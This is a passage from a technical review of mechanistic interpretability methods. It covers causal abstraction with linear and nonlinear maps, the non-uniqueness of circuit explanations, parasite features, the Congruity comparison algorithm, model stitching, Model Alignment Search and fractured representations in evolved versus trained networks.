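One algorithm, which copies the first vector and then computes the answer in a single step, stayed at about 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues found evidence that the layers contain the first vector, and they suspect that their nonlinear map was too small to use it. So even if a perfect map exists, as in the theorem, training may not be able to find it in practice.

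The second task used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. A typical prompt introduces Juana and Kristi and ends with an unfinished sentence in which Kristi gives something to someone, which the model should complete with "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. Yet nonlinear maps fitted the algorithm to models of every size, and the fit was perfect for models with random weights. The algorithm fitted the smaller models somewhat less well after training than before.

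A model with random weights can't identify who receives the gift, so its perfect score must depend on what the map has learned. A high IIA can therefore mean that the map has learned to solve the task, using the network to store information and produce names.

Training the network did change how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. A nonlinear map with eight layers gave nearly perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. A map with four layers did almost as well, apart from a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The linear map improved roughly in step with the model's accuracy and came close to a perfect fit only when the model was fully trained.

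This pattern suggests that the trained model represents the variable in a simple way that the random model lacks. Sutter and colleagues therefore lean towards linear maps in this case, but say they cannot justify the preference formally. Linear maps also sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's own accuracy, so they too may learn part of the task. The paper calls the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers use only linear maps, they may miss variables that the network stores nonlinearly, but without that restriction they have no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

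### Listing every explanation of a small network

One network may fit many algorithms even without complicated maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could list and test every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes the XOR of two inputs.

An explanation in their sense states which algorithm the network runs and where in the network it runs. Researchers usually search for one in either of two ways. Some first find a circuit, a subset of the network that does the task by itself, and then work out what its units compute. Others start with an algorithm and look for units that behave like its variables under interchange interventions. Each approach could fail to give a unique answer in two ways, and Méloux and colleagues found all four failures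 in a single network:

| What might not be unique | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit | Does it compute XOR without the rest of the network? | 85 circuits pass |
| What a given circuit computes | Can each unit be read as a logic gate, consistently with the units that feed it? | 535.8 readings per circuit on average |
| The algorithm | Is IIA 100%? | Both of the algorithms tried pass |
| The location of a given algorithm | Is IIA 100%, with no unnecessary restriction of the map? | 159 mappings pass across the two algorithms |

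Many algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. Their intermediate results differ. Méloux and colleagues found 45,543 explanations by starting with circuits and 159 by starting with algorithms.

They then trained networks with two to five units in each hidden layer to compute various logic gates. Among networks with at least one valid explanation, the median number of explanations rose over this range of sizes from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. The circuit counts are lower bounds, because the search considered only circuits that leave out more than 30% of the network.

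Some of these differences may not be important. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different units, but a network may contain the same quantity twice. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) also notes that the map between a given pair of models need not be unique. Differences over which algorithm the network runs are more serious, because the explanations then give different meanings to the intermediate results.

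Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the decline was no longer significant beyond four gates. The last few layers of a larger image classifier, trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, contained 3,209 valid circuits, which also suggests that the problem isn't confined to XOR. If the earlier layers have at least one valid circuit, the whole network has at least 3,209. The experiments don't establish how many explanations fit a large language model, where nobody can list all the candidates.

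### When the data hide the difference

A test can also credit the wrong variable if the inputs are too limited. Suppose a network has two inputs, x1 and x2. Hidden unit p copies x1, hidden unit q copies x2, and the output copies p, so x2 never affects the output. But suppose the available data contain only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1), so x1 and x2 are always equal.

A simpler model is a chain of three variables: an input Y1, a middle variable Y2 that copies Y1, and an output Y3 that copies Y2. We match Y1 with x2, Y2 with p, and Y3 with the network's output. The network and the model agree on both available inputs. If we set p to 1 on the input (0, 0), the network outputs 1, and so does the model when we set Y2 to 1. The match holds for every setting of p on both inputs, yet it implies that the output comes from x2.

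On the input (1, 0), the model takes x2 as its input and wrongly predicts 0, while the network outputs 1. The map only selects variables, so a rule that limits maps to simple ones would accept it.

One response is to attach the condition "x1 equals x2" to the explanation. This makes its predictions correct, and people who want to explain typical behaviour may have good reason to accept explanations limited to a narrow set of inputs. But the mechanism it describes, in which x2 produces the output, is still wrong. No finite set of tests can rule out every mistake of this kind, because for any network that passes, we can describe another that behaves identically on the tested inputs and differently on one more. Extending an explanation to new inputs therefore always requires some assumption about how the network behaves on them.

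### Allowing only linear maps

Allowing only linear maps would rule out the recoding that makes B look like A, because XOR isn't a linear function of real-valued activations. It would also rule out the construction in the 2025 theorem. Geiger and colleagues cite research that assumes linear maps are enough to find the relevant variables in arithmetic, factual recall, game playing and many other tasks. Linearity also has a practical justification, since later layers can easily use information that is stored linearly.

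The assumption that networks store causal variables linearly doesn't always hold. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use a vector's direction to store a symbol's identity and its magnitude to store the symbol's position. No linear map can separate the symbols stored at different positions. As of 2025, they knew of no pretrained large language model that had been shown to store a causal variable nonlinearly, although some features need several linear dimensions. The lack of examples may be partly because most researchers search only for linear representations.

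Linear maps can also create false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers a language model that chooses a singular or plural verb to match the subject. They add a unit g that is −1 for a masculine subject and +1 for a feminine one. No other part of the model takes this unit as input, so adding it can't change the model's behaviour. Yet a linear map can make gender appear to control the verb.

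We can see how by adding numbers to their example. Let n be the activation that controls the verb, with −1 for singular and +1 for plural. Both "the man" and "the woman" are singular, so n is −1 for each. We describe the layer by g and m = n − g, which is an invertible linear recoding. For "the man", g is −1 and m is 0. If we copy only g = 1 from "the woman" and keep m at 0, n changes from −1 to m + g = 1, and the verb becomes plural even though both phrases are singular.

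The result is also a normal state, the one that "the women" would produce, so a penalty on abnormal activations, like the one Grant and colleagues added to DAS, wouldn't necessarily catch this kind of error.

Sutter, Yao and colleagues call such a variable a parasite feature. They prove that an invertible linear map can create one whenever one direction in a layer separates the inputs clearly enough and another controls the output strongly enough. The two directions can be unrelated, even at right angles. A similar theorem with stricter conditions covers rotations, so limiting DAS to rotations, as in its original form, doesn't fully remove the problem.

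They found gender-to-verb features in Pythia-1B with a map that rotates a layer and then applies a linear function to only two of its dimensions. English verbs don't depend on gender in this way. Their test on addition is more worrying, because it concerns a variable that researchers had reason to expect. In 27 + 64 = 91, the ones digits add up to 11, so we carry 1 to the tens. If we replace this carry with the "no carry" from 18 + 11, the answer should become 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B, but the slightly more flexible map found one that changed the answers as predicted.

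Sutter, Yao and colleagues then removed the two dimensions that the map had found. The model's accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% when they removed two random dimensions. The small drop is strong evidence that the model barely needed the two dimensions, even though they could control the answer. It isn't proof, because language models can compensate for missing parts. They also used the same information about carrying to change the answer by amounts other than ten, which makes it less likely that the original match had found the model's own way of carrying.

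They contrast this with ordinary number agreement, where singular and plural subjects already lie in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. The same direction can then separate the inputs and control the output. In the two parasite cases, the direction that separated the inputs was at right angles to the one that controlled the output, in the plane that the map found. A plot of the intervened states can therefore help identify a false match. But directions that aren't at right angles may still be unrelated, so a plot that looks normal doesn't rule out a false match.

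### Preferring simple maps and testing new inputs

Researchers could count a map's complexity against an explanation instead of banning complicated maps. For the network with units a, b and c, this would favour B's algorithm, which needs no recoding. The experiments with Pythia also suggest that a map's complexity is informative, since simple maps fitted the model better as it learned the task.

It is hard to decide how much complexity a given level of accuracy justifies. Sutter, Minder and colleagues compare this with an earlier debate about probes, small models trained to predict a variable from a network's activations. A powerful enough probe can learn to compute the variable itself. Researchers proposed controls for how much a probe could memorise, measures of the trade-off between its complexity and accuracy, and methods based on the length of its description, but they never settled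 on one. Even a very small increase in flexibility can cause the problem. In the addition experiment, the map that found the false carry went beyond a rotation in only two dimensions.

Preferring simple explanations also doesn't guarantee a unique one. In the small networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, choosing the sparsest circuits still left several candidates. They doubt that one extra unit is reason enough to reject an entirely different explanation.

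Another proposal, a natural response to the lookup table in the theorem, is to require the map to succeed on inputs it wasn't trained on. Sutter, Minder and colleagues agree that generalisation should play a crucial role. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with other names, its IIA was low. If the map had captured a general variable for the order of names, it should have worked on the new names too.

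The value of testing a map on new inputs depends heavily on how different those inputs are. The random language models had passed on held-out sentences, but those sentences used familiar names. The parasite features also worked on held-out inputs. In the example where x1 always equals x2, the two will also be equal in any held-out input from the same source. The recoding that turns B into A is already correct on all eight inputs and all possible swaps, so there are no new inputs on which it could fail. Testing generalisation can expose maps that have memorised their training data, but it can't help us choose between two maps that both generalise perfectly.

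### Combining tests or accepting several explanations

Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test. One would check that the components it leaves out don't matter, which IIA as researchers usually measure it doesn't ensure. The removal test for the carry feature shows what an extra check can add. IIA showed that changing the feature had the predicted effect, while removing it showed that the model hardly used it.

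The parity layer shows why even a combination of tests may not decide between two explanations. If we permanently set the unread unit c to 0, the layer no longer contains enough information to recover A's variable, x1 XOR x2, but the network still computes parity. Both algorithms predict this output, B's because c has no effect, and A's because any change to c that flips u also flips v, which leaves u XOR v the same. The intervention therefore doesn't refute A's algorithm, though we may prefer B's because it doesn't need this cancellation.

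Asking what an internal state represents doesn't settle which maps to allow either, because the answer depends on which maps we allow. Geiger and colleagues list three conditions for an internal state to represent a property: it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can be wrong. The coordinate u meets all three for x1 XOR x2 if we already accept the interventions that the recoding defines. Otherwise, it is unclear whether the network uses u at all.

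A more relaxed response is that an explanation needn't be unique to be useful. Méloux and colleagues point out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different basic quantities but make the same predictions. An explanation of a network might likewise be good enough if it helps people predict or control what the network does. They see this attitude in a dispute over DAS. Some researchers warned that its interventions can work through pathways that are normally dormant, and defenders replied that its results are still useful for prediction and control.

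For the parity layer, this response is quite satisfactory. Someone who plans to overwrite the unit b needs B's description, and someone who plans to change u needs A's. Each description gives correct predictions when used with its own map. The response is less satisfactory for an auditor who wants to know which mechanism produced an answer, because successfully controlling the carry in Llama 3.1 8B didn't show how the model itself adds numbers.

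Accepting several explanations also affects what it means for two networks to match. Suppose one network's layer has the units a, b and c and outputs a XOR b, while another's has u, v and w as its actual units and outputs u XOR v. The networks match exactly if any one-to-one recoding of the layer is allowed, but not if each unit must correspond to one unit in the other network. The first network has units for x1 and x2 XOR x3, while the second has units for x1 XOR x2 and x2 XOR x3.

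## Comparing two trained networks without first interpreting them

Interchange interventions and causal scrubbing both start from a candidate algorithm, such as A's or B's formula for parity. For much of what a large language model does, nobody can write down such a candidate. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Alan Sun and Mariya Toneva try to determine whether two networks use the same algorithm without identifying it. With a reliable method, researchers could study a small model and apply their findings to any larger one that uses the same algorithm.

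### Algorithms as sets of networks

Sun and Toneva define an "interpretation" as an algorithm described with a fixed set of variables. A network implements an interpretation if the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network under one of the permitted maps. Two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Two networks can share an implementation without being equivalent. For any two networks with the same outputs, Sun and Toneva construct a larger network that runs both side by side and averages their outputs, and it counts as an implementation of both. For the parity systems, this larger network has units for both x1 XOR x2 and x2 XOR x3. But if each variable must correspond to its own unit, a network with only A's wiring implements A's algorithm and not B's, because it has no unit for x2 XOR x3. The two algorithms are therefore not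 equivalent.

This result depends on fixing the variables and restricting the maps. Without these restrictions, any two networks with the same outputs share the trivial interpretation with no internal variables. Sun and Toneva also prove that if each network has an unused variable, some one-to-one map turns either network into the other, much as the unread unit c made it possible to treat B's network as A's.

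To allow for approximate matches, they define a distance between two sets of implementations. It uses a distance d(F, G) between two implementations with the same architecture, which measures how much their internal values differ on the task's inputs. For each implementation in either set, we find the distance to the nearest one in the other set. The largest of these distances is the Hausdorff distance, D. For example, if the first set consists of the points 0, 1 and 2 on a line, and the second of 0, 1 and 5, then D is 3, because 5 is 3 away from 2, its nearest neighbour in the first set.

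Interpretive compression, κ, is the largest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. In the example, κ is 2 for the first set and 5 for the second. An interpretation that specifies every weight has only one implementation, so its compression is 0, while a vague one fits many different networks and has high compression.

### Bounds from recorded activations

Nobody can list every implementation of an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva relate D to something researchers can measure. They record the activations of both networks and look for the linear map that best predicts one network's activations from the other's, without stretching any vector. They do this in both directions, and the larger of the two errors is the representation distance, r. Their upper bound is

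D ≤ κ₁ + κ₂ + r + δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ + 2ω.

The last four terms allow for imperfections:

- δ₁ and δ₂ limit the error, for each network, when a linear map predicts the outputs from a layer's activations or the activations from the outputs.
- Δ limits the difference between the two networks' outputs.
- ω limits the error in recovering the internal values that d compares from the layers' activations.

The proof uses one implementation of each interpretation, chosen so that the distance between the two is at most r plus the error terms. Any other implementation of the first interpretation is within κ₁ of the chosen one, and any other implementation of the second is within κ₂. Allowing for these differences makes the bound loose. If the two interpretations are identical, κ₁ and κ₂ have the same value κ, and the bound is at least 2κ even though D is 0. The bound can be small only if the implementations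 of each interpretation barely differ from one another.

The lower bound is

D ≥ (r − δ₁ − δ₂ − Δ) / (L + 1),

where L is the most that a difference between implementations can grow when we pass from their internal values to their layers' activations. The intended meaning is that if the activations differ by more than the error terms can explain, the interpretations must differ too.

However, a lemma in the same paper shows that this can't happen under its assumptions. The first network's activations are within δ₁ of a linear function of its outputs. Those outputs are within Δ of the second network's outputs, which are within δ₂ of a linear function of the second network's activations. Combining these bounds in both directions shows that r is at most δ₁ + δ₂ + Δ. The numerator is therefore never positive, so the bound adds nothing to the fact that a distance can't be negative. Sun and Toneva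 present the two bounds as necessary and sufficient conditions for equivalence, but the support for their method comes mainly from its experiments.

### The Congruity algorithm

Their algorithm, Congruity, asks whether variants of one network resemble each other more than they resemble variants of the other network. It starts with a score s of 0 and repeats the following steps n times:

1. Make two variants of the first network, h₁ and h₁*, by changing components that don't affect its behaviour on the task. Make two variants of the second network, h₂ and h₂*, in the same way.
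2. Record the activations of the variants on a set of inputs.
3. If h₁ is at least as close to h₁* as to h₂, add 1 to s.
4. If h₂ is at least as close to h₂* as to h₁, add 1 to s.

The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|. With n = 10, the algorithm makes 20 comparisons. If both networks' variants come from the same set, each comparison is like a coin toss, so s should be about 10, which gives a score of 1. If variants of the same network are always closer, s is 20 and the score is 0. An s of 15 gives 0.5. Any departure from 10 lowers the score, so chance alone makes the average less than 1. It would be about 0.82 if the 20 comparisons were independent fair coin tosses.

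The formula can give a perfect score to two sets of variants that don't overlap, because s also equals n if one comparison always adds 1 and the other never does. Suppose variants of the first network are 1 apart, variants of the second are 14 apart, and any variant of the first is 10 from any variant of the second. Step 3 always adds 1, since 1 is less than 10, and step 4 never does, since 14 is more than 10, so the score is 1. Reporting the two counts separately would reveal the problem.

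The first step of each round also requires knowing which components are idle. Sun and Toneva reply that this is easier than finding a circuit, because existing methods can quickly score each component's importance. But components that are idle individually may matter together, like the three copies in the earlier majority-vote example. So Congruity doesn't require writing down an algorithm, but it still requires careful causal experiments. The choice of changes also determines how detailed the comparison is.

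### Tests on known and unknown algorithms

Sun and Toneva first used a task with known algorithms. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the six algorithms they wrote begin by sorting the list, and one of these then checks whether odd and even numbers alternate. The other two look for repeats without sorting. One of them replaces each number with the count of smaller numbers in the list, so [3, 1, 2] becomes [2, 0, 1], and [1, 2, 2] becomes [0, 1, 1], which contains a repeat.

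They turned each algorithm into a transformer, then trained 100 variants of each to respond to interventions as the original did. The variants had two to six layers and widths from 32 to 2,048, and all 600 were at least 96% accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm and low between variants of different algorithms. It averaged 0.43 within the group of four sorting algorithms, and 0.01 between that group and the other two algorithms.

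The 0.43 is an average over a four-by-four block of scores that includes each algorithm's comparison with itself. If those four scores are close to 1, the scores between different sorting algorithms average about 0.24. The experiment is good evidence that the comparison can separate some known algorithms despite large differences in architecture. It doesn't test the step that changes idle components, because the researchers made these variants by training new networks.

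The second experiment did use that step. It compared GPT-2 and Pythia language models of 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi, which the model has to complete with the recipient's name. Earlier research had found that the small and medium GPT-2 models use the same circuit for this, and that Pythia models of all sizes use a different one. Sun and Toneva made ten variants of each model by changing the outputs of idle attention heads (the components that move information between tokens). They replaced these outputs with the ones the same heads produce when the names in the sentence are exchanged.

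Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier circuit research, but the families also differ in ways unrelated to this task, so the score might partly reflect the family instead of the algorithm. Two cross-family pairs, Pythia-160M with GPT-2 medium and Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small, had higher scores than this pattern would predict, and Sun and Toneva have no firm explanation.

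In the third experiment, Sun and Toneva compared two tasks within GPT-2: ordinary next-token prediction and naming a word's part of speech after a few examples. The score was 0.48 for all tokens together, no different for articles and prepositions, and significantly higher for closing brackets and quotation marks and for punctuation that ends a sentence. They expected this, since predicting such tokens depends mostly on grammar. But nobody knows the true algorithms here, and the bounds don't apply because they assume a shared task. The baseline of 0.48 also makes it hard to say which score would indicate a shared algorithm.

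### Joining two networks

Model stitching compares two networks by connecting the first layers of one, the "sender", to the last layers of the other, the "receiver", through a small trained layer called the stitch. Researchers usually limit the stitch to a linear map plus a constant, and leave all other weights fixed. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver, they call the two networks compatible at that layer. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) proposed stitching as a standard diagnostic tool, while noting that it takes more computation than similarity scores because it requires training.

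Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, reported that stitches in small image networks could be highly accurate even when they connected a late layer of the sender to a much earlier layer of the receiver. They therefore suspected that the stitches were finding activations that led to similar results without reproducing the ones the receiver normally used.

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, showed that stitching can succeed even when the two networks represent very different information. They trained one network to classify digits by shape and another to classify images by background colour. They trained the stitches on images in which each digit always had its own colour. At every layer they tried, with the colour network as sender and the shape network as receiver, the stitched network was more accurate than the shape network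 alone.

Information about shape might still have leaked through the colour network. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used patches of colour with no digits, and a receiver trained only on greyscale digits. The combined network classified the colours with 100% accuracy, compared with the receiver's 99.0% on digits.

Suppose, for example, that the sender's activation is −1 for red and 1 for green, and that the receiver's activation is normally 3 for the digit 0 and 7 for the digit 1. A stitch that doubles the activation and adds 5 turns red into "0" and green into "1". Such a stitch needs only two well-separated clusters and labels that pair them with the receiver's classes, regardless of what information produced the clusters.

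Smith and colleagues therefore tried replacing the sender network with clusters, made by generating a random vector for each class and adding noise. They also tested larger image networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. One sender was trained on ImageNet pictures restyled so that texture no longer indicated the object, and one receiver classified birds by their songs. The table gives the accuracy of the combined networks for stitches placed before different parts of the receiver.

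| Sender and receiver | First block | Third block | Fifth block | Final layer | Receiver on its own task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random clusters to ImageNet | 4.8% | 96.6% | 100% | 100% | 76.1% |
| ImageNet to birdsong | 15.4% | 25.0% | 75.6% | 88.4% | 78.0% |
| Restyled ImageNet to ImageNet | 10.6% | 17.6% | 45.5% | 49.2% | 76.1% |

By this measure, random clusters match the ImageNet network better than a network trained on restyled versions of the same pictures does. Failures are also hard to interpret, because there may be no suitable linear map, training may not have found one, or the sender may be worse at its task. Smith and colleagues think the last explanation is likely for the restyled pictures. So stitching can show that a receiver can use a sender's activations after a simple conversion, but not that the two networks rely on the same features of the input.

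Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, propose a correction. For each training image, they start with random noise and adjust it until the sender's activations almost match those for the image. They train the stitch on these artificial inputs, using the receiver's own responses as targets, and test it on ordinary images. If the sender tracks colour and the receiver tracks shape, an artificial input may have the right colour but no recognisable digit. The receiver's response is then a poor guide to the digit, so the stitch learns a map that works badly on ordinary images. Using the original class labels as targets would hide the mismatch, because each artificial input keeps the label of the image it was made from.

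The correction reduced the misleading matches between networks trained on different cues. With it, networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their inputs also appeared less similar to ordinary networks than they had in earlier stitching results. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective standard for a meaningful match, so they judged the method by whether its results agreed with intuition.

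### Exchanging activations in both directions

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole activation vector, so it doesn't test which parts of the vector matter. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, combines stitching with distributed alignment search (DAS) to exchange only selected information. Model Alignment Search (MAS) trains a matrix for each network that rotates and rescales its activations, so that the information to be exchanged occupies the same coordinates in both. If h₁ is the target activation in network 1 and h₂ is the source activation in network 2, the altered activation is

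h_new = W₁⁻¹[(I − P)W₁h₁ + P W₂h₂].

P selects the coordinates to copy, as in DAS. Suppose network 1 stores a count in its first coordinate, and network 2 stores twice the count in its second. The target state, from network 1, is (3, 7), which has a count of 3. The source state, from network 2, is (4, 10), which has a count of 5. W₁ leaves its input unchanged, while W₂ swaps the two coordinates and halves them, which turns the source into (5, 2). Copying the first coordinate of this into the target gives (5, 7), and network 1 should then behave as if it had counted to 5.

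Grant trains the matrices on exchanges from network 1 to network 2, from 2 to 1, and within each network, and reports the accuracy in the worst direction. The exchanges within a network help to exclude information that the network carries but doesn't use. For example, System C from the first section computes h = x1 XOR x2 but doesn't use it. A stitch from C to A could pass h to A, which does use it. But exchanging h between two runs of C has no effect on C's output, so a test of h in both directions would fail.

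The main experiments used small networks that read 1 to 20 symbols and then had to print the same number of responses. In recurrent networks trained from different random starting weights, MAS could transfer the behaviour through as few as four dimensions. A stitch of rank two, which passes on only two dimensions, was almost perfect. According to Grant, this is because stitching can use activity that doesn't affect the sender's behaviour, and because it needs only one workable activation for each response, however much the receiver's activations normally vary.

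MAS can also compare how networks trained on different tasks encode a particular quantity. Grant trained other networks to print the count's remainder after division by 4, or the count rounded to the nearest multiple of 3. DAS found a single number variable in each of these networks and in the original ones. But MAS transferred the number less well between networks trained on different tasks than DAS did within a network, so two networks can both fit a model with a number variable and still encode the number differently.

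In a more practical test, Grant fine-tuned a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters to be toxic or non-toxic. Exchanges between toxic models were more accurate than exchanges between toxic and non-toxic ones, but exchanges between non-toxic models were not. The test therefore only modestly supports using MAS to diagnose a suspect model by comparing it with known ones.

A high MAS score means that later parts of both networks can use the exchanged information in the same way, but the earlier parts may have computed it by different methods. A low score may mean only that a rotation with rescaling was too simple to align the networks, or that training didn't find the right one. Grant also notes that MAS may not remove all irrelevant activity. Because MAS trains its maps to make exchanges succeed, several different explanations may fit the results, as with DAS.

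### Similarity scores from recordings

The comparisons that need the least computation use only recorded activations, without stitching the networks together or exchanging activations between them. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) records each network's activations on the same inputs, computes how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs, and correlates the two networks' sets of similarities. Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also compares such patterns of similarity. Neither method depends on which unit is which, so researchers don't have to match units between the networks first.

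These scores are computed without setting any variable while the network runs, so they aren't interventional tests. Systems A and C would get a perfect score because their recorded variables always agree, although only A uses h. The opposite error is also possible, because multiplying by 100 an activation that a network never uses can change a similarity score without changing the network's behaviour. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) describes both types of error and cites two studies in which such scores often failed on benchmarks of function.

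Grant found a similar discrepancy on the counting task. Recurrent networks keep a running count in their hidden state, while the transformers recompute the number from earlier tokens at each step. Overwriting one hidden state in a transformer therefore doesn't give it a new count, and MAS scores between the two kinds of network were low. RSA and CKA suggested more similarity. But RSA gave low scores to the input layers of recurrent networks that differed only in their starting weights, even though MAS could exchange information between those layers. These low scores were partly due to correlating the ranks of the similarities, and they rose almost to their maximum when Grant correlated the similarities themselves.

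Similarity scores can still help predict whether a stitch will work. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows that kernel alignment, a measure closely related to CKA, can bound the error after stitching. But the experiments with colours and random clusters limit what we can conclude from a successful stitch.

Congruity also compares networks using recordings. It uses interventions to find idle components and make variants, but it never tests whether changing an important variable has the same effect in both networks. A high score is therefore indirect evidence of interventional equivalence, even when researchers have correctly identified the idle components.

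Researchers sometimes have only recordings of one system, as is often the case when they compare a network with a brain. Grant adapted MAS for this situation and tested it on two artificial networks, treating one as if researchers could only record from it. The adapted method searches the recordings for a state with the value that an exchange should produce, and trains the altered activation to resemble it. Grant then checked the result with real interventions on the network treated as record-only, and the adapted method worked better than stitching. Researchers usually couldn't make this check on a real brain.

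## Networks with the same outputs and different internals

Two networks can give the same outputs but work differently inside. This difference may never matter to anyone who uses them, or it may show up in their outputs as soon as someone retrains them or gives them unfamiliar inputs. Researchers have studied which happens by fixing what a network must output and comparing several ways of producing it.

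### Two networks that draw the same skull

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Each picture was drawn by a small network that took a pixel's position and distance from the centre and output the pixel's colour. Users saw 15 pictures at a time and picked the parents of the next 15, which an evolutionary algorithm produced by randomly changing the parents' weights and occasionally adding units or connections. Nobody set a target. Users could continue from pictures that others had published, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

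Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, rewrote the network that generates the skull image as an ordinary layered network that does the same computation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same architecture, starting from random weights, to reproduce the colours of all 65,536 pixels. The two skulls look identical. The researchers repeated the experiment with a butterfly and an apple.

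Since the inputs are pixel positions, we can also draw each hidden unit's activations as a picture. In the evolved skull network, these pictures become symmetric in the early layers and stay that way, and different units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the pictures are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only in the output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Some weights in the evolved skull network open the mouth or make an eye wink, and one weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight distorts the picture with no obvious meaning and usually breaks its symmetry. The paper shows examples chosen to present each network at its best, but the results for every weight are public.

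The paper calls the trained network's organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate mechanisms do what a single mechanism could do, such as drawing the two halves of a symmetric face. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs unrelated ones. The paper hypothesises that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce this kind of representation.

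The trained network still looked disorderly when Kumar and colleagues looked for comparable order in combinations of units instead of single units. They redrew the activations along their principal components and also changed the weights in random directions. Networks with only ReLU units looked disorderly too.

This is good evidence that networks with very different internals can produce the same picture, but weaker evidence about why the internals differ. The experiment covers three pictures, and the researchers judged the results by eye. Each target was the output of an evolved network, so a tidy solution was certain to exist, which isn't true of most training data. The two searches, evolution and gradient descent, also differed in several ways at once. The skull's ancestors were symmetric long before they looked like skulls, and Kumar and colleagues think this order of discovery matters.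 They also cite earlier work in which the same kind of evolution, aimed at a fixed picture, produced larger networks than Picbreeder's users had found. This suggests that a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

Gradient descent can find more orderly solutions when training includes an extra penalty. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a network to draw the butterfly while a second network tried to compress each hidden unit's pattern of activations into two numbers and reconstruct it. They penalised the first network when the reconstruction was poor. The resulting butterfly was nearly identical to the one from ordinary training, but the hidden units' patterns followed the butterfly's symmetry more closely.

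They also tested whether this kind of training has a measurable benefit. Small transformers that learn division modulo 97 often fit their training problems long before they can solve new ones, a delay known as grokking. In one ordinary run, the model solved 99% of the training problems within 1,000 steps but took about 79,000 steps to solve 99% of the held-out ones. With the fastest version of the new method, the median run needed about one-twelfth as many steps as with ordinary training. Regular internals may explain the speedup, but the penalty changes the whole course of training, so the speedup alone doesn't prove that they do.

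The claim that large language models have fractured representations is conjecture. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three attempts, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. They take this as evidence that it used different mechanisms for different objects. But they didn't examine GPT-3's internals, and a single mechanism could make the same mistakes if it received some inputs in a poor form. GPT-4 solved both problems, and they suggest that it may have acquired one general mechanism or may have enough separate ones to cover every common case.

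The second possibility makes the hypothesis hard to test from outputs alone, because correct answers can't be evidence against it. Studies of internals would give better evidence, and the paper cites several that found collections of narrow rules in models that play Othello or do arithmetic. But finding such rules in one model doesn't show that a tidier model with the same behaviour would generalise or learn better. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (Thomas, 2025) argues on theoretical grounds that we should expect disorder because training for predictive accuracy puts little or no pressure on a network to keep its mechanisms separate, but it leaves experiments to future work.

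### One linear map, many representations

In networks without activation functions, we can describe every possible set of internals exactly. Consider two networks that both output their two inputs unchanged.

- The plain network computes h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, then outputs h1 and h2.
- The mixed network computes h1 = 3x1 + 2x2 and h2 = x1 + x2, then outputs h1 − 2h2 and 3h2 − h1.

| | Plain | Mixed |
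|---|---|---|
| Activations on (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (3, 1) |
| Activations on (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Cosine similarity of those activations | 0 | 0.99 |
| Output on (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Output on (1, 0) after setting h1 to 0 | (0, 0) | (−2, 3) |

If W1 and W2 are the weight matrices of the two layers, the network computes W2W1x. For any invertible matrix Q, we can replace W1 with QW1 and W2 with W2Q⁻¹ without changing the output, because Q⁻¹ and Q cancel. In the example, Q has the rows (3, 2) and (1, 1).

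Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, derive all the two-layer linear networks that fit a given dataset as well as possible, including those this recipe misses. They distinguish four classes, which overlap:

| Class | Requirement beyond fitting the data | Similarities between hidden activations |
|---|---|---|
| General | None | Almost arbitrary |
| Least-squares | The overall map W2W1 is as small as possible | Almost arbitrary |
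| Minimum representation-norm | Hidden activations and output weights are as small as possible | Fixed by the data |
| Minimum weight-norm | The weights of both layers are as small as possible | Fixed by the data |

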